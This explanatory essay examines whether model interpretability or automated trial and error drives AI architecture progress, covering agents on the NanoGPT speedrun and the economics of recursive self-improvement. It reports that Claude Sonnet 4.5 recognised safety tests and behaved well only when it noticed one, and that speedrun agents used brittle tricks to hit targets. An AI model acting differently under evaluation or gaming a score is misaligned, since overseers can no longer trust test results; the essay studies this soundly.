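Earlier inspection may have influenced the design indirectly. Other researchers had identified attention sinks in 2023, and one group had already used gates to prevent extreme values inside smaller models. But the paper introduces its own study with a result from an ablation, an ordinary form of trial and error. A competing method that chose between several versions of each head still worked when only one version was left, which suggested that much of the benefit came from its gate.

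### Did cheaper methods get there first?

The gated-attention study shows how strong an alternative trial and error is to understanding a model's internals. A laboratory that could spend $250,000 could have found the gate without knowing about attention sinks, as long as it had a reasonable list of places to put one. Proxy runs can settle most questions of this size, and automated search could extend the list.

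Inspection should have the greatest advantage over trial and error when a fault appears only in the largest models, because a laboratory can examine the model it already has but can't afford to retrain it many times. None of these four cases involved such a fault. Zeiler and Fergus trained their revised network on a single graphics chip, the checkerboards appeared without training, the recall test for H3 needed only small models, and attention sinks were easy to see in models far smaller than frontier ones. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about the situation where the cost argument is strongest.

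The closest evidence is that researchers have predicted training instabilities by tracking simple quantities inside small models. Qiu and colleagues also found that their gate cut the largest internal values about elevenfold, which they think may explain why training became more stable. Such measurements are much easier to produce than a full account of what a network computes, and laboratories can use them to spot problems in a large run before it fails. If rising costs make inspection worthwhile, these simple measurements may benefit first.

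The four cases from these twelve years are also a selective sample. People remember the times when looking inside a model seemed to help, and no one has counted the times when it produced a convincing explanation but no improvement.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Many people who study model internals do so to make AI safer. If their findings also help developers build more powerful systems, publishing them could increase the danger. In 2023 two interpretability researchers described this problem and asked colleagues for their views.

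They concluded that there was no general answer, and that a researcher should compare how much a finding helps with alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with how much it helps make them more capable. They proposed showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They accepted that interpreting particular networks had so far produced very few gains in capability, but warned that this might only be because the methods were still too weak to be useful for anything.

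H3 became the standard example of the danger because its designers had openly credited safety-minded research. One of the two researchers replied that H3 was weak evidence of the danger. Other inventors had credited interpretability, but as far as he knew, none of their designs had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. He added that a single exception could still have a very large effect. Another critic went further, saying that this kind of research had produced almost no gain in capability, and asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, whose benefits were still unproven.

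People who agreed about the record drew opposite conclusions from it. Some thought secrecy would do more harm than good, because tools improve when many people use them and open publication attracts researchers to the field. Others expected the danger to arise if the research succeeded. One argued that reliable alignment would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also design far better models. In 2019, Olah accepted that deliberate design would speed up AI progress if it worked, but he was willing to bet that the safety benefits would be greater.

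The dispute and the argument from cost both depend on why inspection has produced few improvements, which is uncertain. If trial and error is better at finding them, open publication is fairly safe and interpretability won't do much to offset rising training costs. If the reason is that nobody yet understands models well enough, both conclusions could change quickly.

### What laboratories use it for

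Statements from laboratories since 2025 give little support to the idea that inspecting a model's internals will soon replace trial and error. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, a goal it described as still far out of reach. It would focus instead on practical safety problems and measure its progress on specific tasks.

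The team reached this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few meaningful features. For much of 2024 it judged these tools by how accurately and simply they reproduced that activity, but it learned more by trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on such features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. Interpretability researchers therefore needed trial and error to find out whether their own explanations were useful.

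The gated-attention researchers, most of whom belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, make a more direct claim about training. They say the gate allows higher learning rates and makes models easier to scale. However, they were testing their own method, and their largest model used only 2.54 billion parameters per token.

Anthropic has used interpretability to correct a test result. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, its rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests had fallen to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

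That experiment is relevant to Olah's argument about information, although it didn't suggest a better architecture. A laboratory that had looked only at the score would have drawn a false conclusion from its trial. As models get better at recognising tests, laboratories may need to examine their internals even to get reliable results from trial and error.

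## Can AI systems take over the trial and error?

Studying a model's internals has rarely led to a better design, but a laboratory can still make trial and error cheaper by automating it. Google researchers automated the search for network architectures in 2016. Newer systems use language models that write and test their own changes to training code. These systems can try far more kinds of change than architecture search could, but every test still costs money.

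### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, people define a set of possible networks and a program searches them for the best one. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le described an influential version in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small recurrent network, called the controller, generated a description of an image classifier one setting at a time, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The system built the classifier, trained it and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. High accuracy served as a reward, which made the controller more likely to generate similar descriptions.

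The search trained 12,800 networks and used 800 graphics chips for 28 days. Later methods cut the computation about a thousandfold, mainly by having all the candidate networks share one set of parameters instead of training each one from scratch.

The search often added little. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same set of options that a leading method, DARTS, had searched. Their best network had a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, slightly better than the 55.7 of the one DARTS had found. Random picks did about as well because people had already done most of the design work when they chose the options. If almost every network in the set is decent, the best one is only slightly better than the average.

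The best architectures found by automated search also lost their advantage over human designs. The NAS cell lost its lead once researchers tuned the LSTM properly, and the Evolved Transformer fell behind the ordinary transformer at larger sizes. Olah had expected that deliberate design would find it very hard to beat automated search, but in language models the human designs did better.

### Agents that edit the code

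A language-model agent can try any change it can express in code. It reads the training program and earlier results, edits the program, runs it and reads the outcome before trying again. It can also fix its own errors and borrow ideas from published papers. As in the older method, whether a change is kept usually depends on its score.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a pool of programs. In each round it shows some of the best ones to a Gemini model, asks for changes, scores the new versions automatically and adds the good ones to the pool. In one case, it found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. On a run the size of Grok 4's, 1% is worth about $7 million at the prices used earlier. The faster code computes the same result, so nobody has to predict whether the gain will hold in a full-size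 run. But the two percentages imply that the operation took only about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (July 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that a Chinese research team built to search for new model architectures. Its language-model agents proposed forms of linear attention, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, the team claimed 106 state-of-the-art designs.

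The claim is much weaker than the title. Most of the search used models with about 20 million parameters, and the larger tests stopped at a few hundred million, so the rankings might not hold in large models. Even if all 1,773 designs were only as good as the baseline, the random variation that the Tencent team measured would put the best one about 0.7 points above it on average. Retesting the winners removes some of that effect but doesn't show whether the rankings hold in large models.

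The team also reported a "scaling law" for discovery, because the number of successful designs rose steadily with GPU-hours. The system kept finding designs that met a fixed standard, but the count doesn't show whether the designs kept getting better.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the company's own test of how much its models could speed up the code that trains a small language model. The speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. The test runs on a CPU node, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, so its hardware is very different from that of a real training run. A large speedup is also easier to reach when nobody has optimised the starting code. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, warns that agents may solve "textbook" problems well without being able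 to improve highly optimised code.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already spent two years optimising it. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next, sometimes with hints as detailed as a description of the improvement. The agents struggled on the 19 tasks even with hints.

By March 2026, agents were contributing to new records. METR's April 2026 history of the contest counts 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Four of them credit an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four involved a deep idea, although one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. The available documentation doesn't show how many failed attempts came first or how closely people directed the agents.

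In May 2026 the computing company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer, starting values and other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using roughly 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

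Prime Intellect said on X that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but that neither improved on the baseline in a phase where every idea had to pass a novelty check. A critic replied that almost all the gains came from copying human records and proposals. That matters less than it may seem, because people also made most of their progress by borrowing. In METR's classification, techniques imported from elsewhere account for a 6.7-fold speedup in the main contest, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold and new inventions for 1.6-fold. But borrowing depends on somebody else inventing something, and the speedrun's later records relied more on invention than the early ones did.

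#### Comparing agents with people by cost

Because counting records doesn't show whether agents are good value, METR's July 2026 study proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones.

Two prolific contestants estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. This and other evidence suggested that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour at $150 an hour. METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and 32 H100 chips and started them from a record set in March 2026.

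The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation and disappeared when METR reran the code. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of the first gain and 50% of the second. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the loss touched the target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants.

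These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The more informative result is that agents made cheap gains early and then slowed down much faster than people did.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples. The robot quickly picks everything within its reach, so running it again, paying for more hours or adding copies achieves little. A person can then continue with the higher apples at the same cost as before. In this model, a better agent is valuable mainly because it can reach higher apples.

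Newer models seem to get better results. Prime Intellect later made 153 autonomous runs with 18 models on the step-counting contest. The table gives results from its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, where fewer steps are better.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
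| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 cut another 9% from the number of steps after its first day, by which time METR's agents would have run out of improvements. The two contests differ, and METR did not test Fable 5, so it is unclear how much of the gap in results comes from the model. Each result is also the best of several attempts.

### Can agents do the rest of the research?

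A speedrun comes with a question and a score, but in much of research, people have to decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to give up. To test whether agents can do this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

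One question was how language models represent and switch between personas. The other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from those a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, a separate budget for experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators in advance, and most had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

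The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The agents then tested these hypotheses on tiny, hand-made datasets, dropped them when the results were negative, and wrote up the failure as a finding. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

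Two papers are a small sample, and neither addressed a question about improving an architecture. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. But another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures. The results suggest that the agents were weak at judging which experiments were worth running, which is also the skill that saves the most compute.

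### If every trial needs compute, does cheap labour help?

Suppose a laboratory's staff produce 100 ideas a month, it has enough compute to test them all, and 5 work. AI systems then raise the number of ideas to 1,000 a month, but the laboratory can still test only 100. The extra labour helps only if it gets more out of the same compute. If the AI systems can pick out the 100 most promising ideas, perhaps 10 will work instead of 5. If they find a way to get the same answer from a test that uses half the compute, the laboratory can run 200 tests.

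Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The table shows how output changes as labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times more labour | 100 times more labour | Unlimited labour |
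|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the companies changed their mix of inputs as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute in the ordinary way, but at −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size the compute could run. AI systems doing research could speed up progress enormously if the first estimate is right, but would add nothing if the second is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the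 findings inconclusive.

The conflict depends on whether small test runs can settle research questions. If they can, researchers can answer more questions with the same chips by designing better experiments. If only nearly full-size runs can, the number of answers depends on how many of those runs researchers can do.

Both may be true at different stages. In the staged search described earlier, testing 100 ideas in small runs used only about 1% of the compute, while three runs at 10²⁵ FLOP used nearly all the rest. Testing 1,000 ideas would therefore add only about 10% to the total, so cheap labour could greatly increase the number of ideas tested in small runs, but not the number tested in the final large runs.

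Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to the compute argument in 2025. He thought capable AI researchers would find ways around a shortage by choosing experiments better, stopping hopeless ones early and learning more from small runs. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. He pointed out that laboratories could run fewer experiments near the size of their largest runs than a decade earlier, yet progress had not slowed. This is suggestive, but the largest runs grew throughout that decade, and the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found could hide a slowdown in discovery.

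The speedrun gives more direct evidence, though only a little. METR's two contestants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and had set 25 records between them, which comes to about $280 per record. One of them said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". For most of METR's agents, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, and the best gains were worth only one or two human records. METR thinks its setup wasted chip time. But so far, agents have tended to replace human thought with more trials, so they need more compute for each improvement than people do.

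Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI systems improve algorithms, the next systems will be better at improving algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, each round has to make the next one faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, reduces this to a product of three numbers:

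return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points gained from better algorithms > 1

The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which builds on the combined benchmark scale described earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They use the relationship between compute and the index to estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. The middle number, the increase in research effort for each point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

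They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, the highest estimate was twofold, which would give about 4% per point.

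The threshold is much less certain than the comparison makes it look. It changes with the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Assumption about algorithmic progress | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold per year (the paper's assumption) | 15% |
| 10-fold per year (Anson Ho's best guess) | 7% |
| Half the paper's rate, if training compute stopped growing | 31% |

With Ho's rate and the fourfold productivity figure, the feedback would already be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The last row allows for scale-dependent inventions, whose gains would stop growing when compute does. Forethought illustrates this effect with a halving and accepts that it could "very plausibly block" such an acceleration. Ho makes both corrections in his survey for Epoch AI and concludes that the acceleration is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He estimates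 about a 15% chance that software will progress by five orders of magnitude in a single year after AI research is automated.

Data is a weaker objection to automated research, according to Forethought's September 2026 analysis. A laboratory can reuse the same text in every experiment, so more experiments don't require more data. However, today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts and programs written by people. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and its successors may understand the new design less well than the old one. Training data will also be harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. Reasoning without measurements, Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

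Activity inside AI laboratories can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September 2026 it said that it had still seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, though there may have been a smaller speedup. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors write that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

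### What automated search finds and what it misses

Automated search works best when tests are quick and cheap and a good result will hold at full scale. The search for faster code for an existing calculation meets all three conditions, as AlphaEvolve showed. Tuning, finding bugs and combining published methods meet the first two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise predicts that AI will help more with running models efficiently than with architecture, where ideas are more expensive to test.

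Some of these easy targets have limited room for improvement. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Once agents have used up such gains, overall progress depends on the parts they can't improve, so progress could speed up for a while and then return to its old pace.

A program that keeps a change only if it improves the score is most likely to discard ideas that perform badly at first. Like the searches described earlier, it is biased towards changes that help small models, and running more trials doesn't correct this.

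If compute stopped growing, the bias would do less harm, because methods that work in small runs would then be the useful ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found so many inventions that favour large runs because they expected their runs to get larger. AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips might look for different inventions.

While budgets are growing, the remedy is still to rank ideas by their trend across several sizes. At the prices used earlier, the four-size test costs about $4,600 per idea. Testing 10,000 ideas that way would cost about $46 million, whereas the 10,000 speedrun trials cost roughly $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour. No university group could pay $46 million, but it is about 1% of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs.
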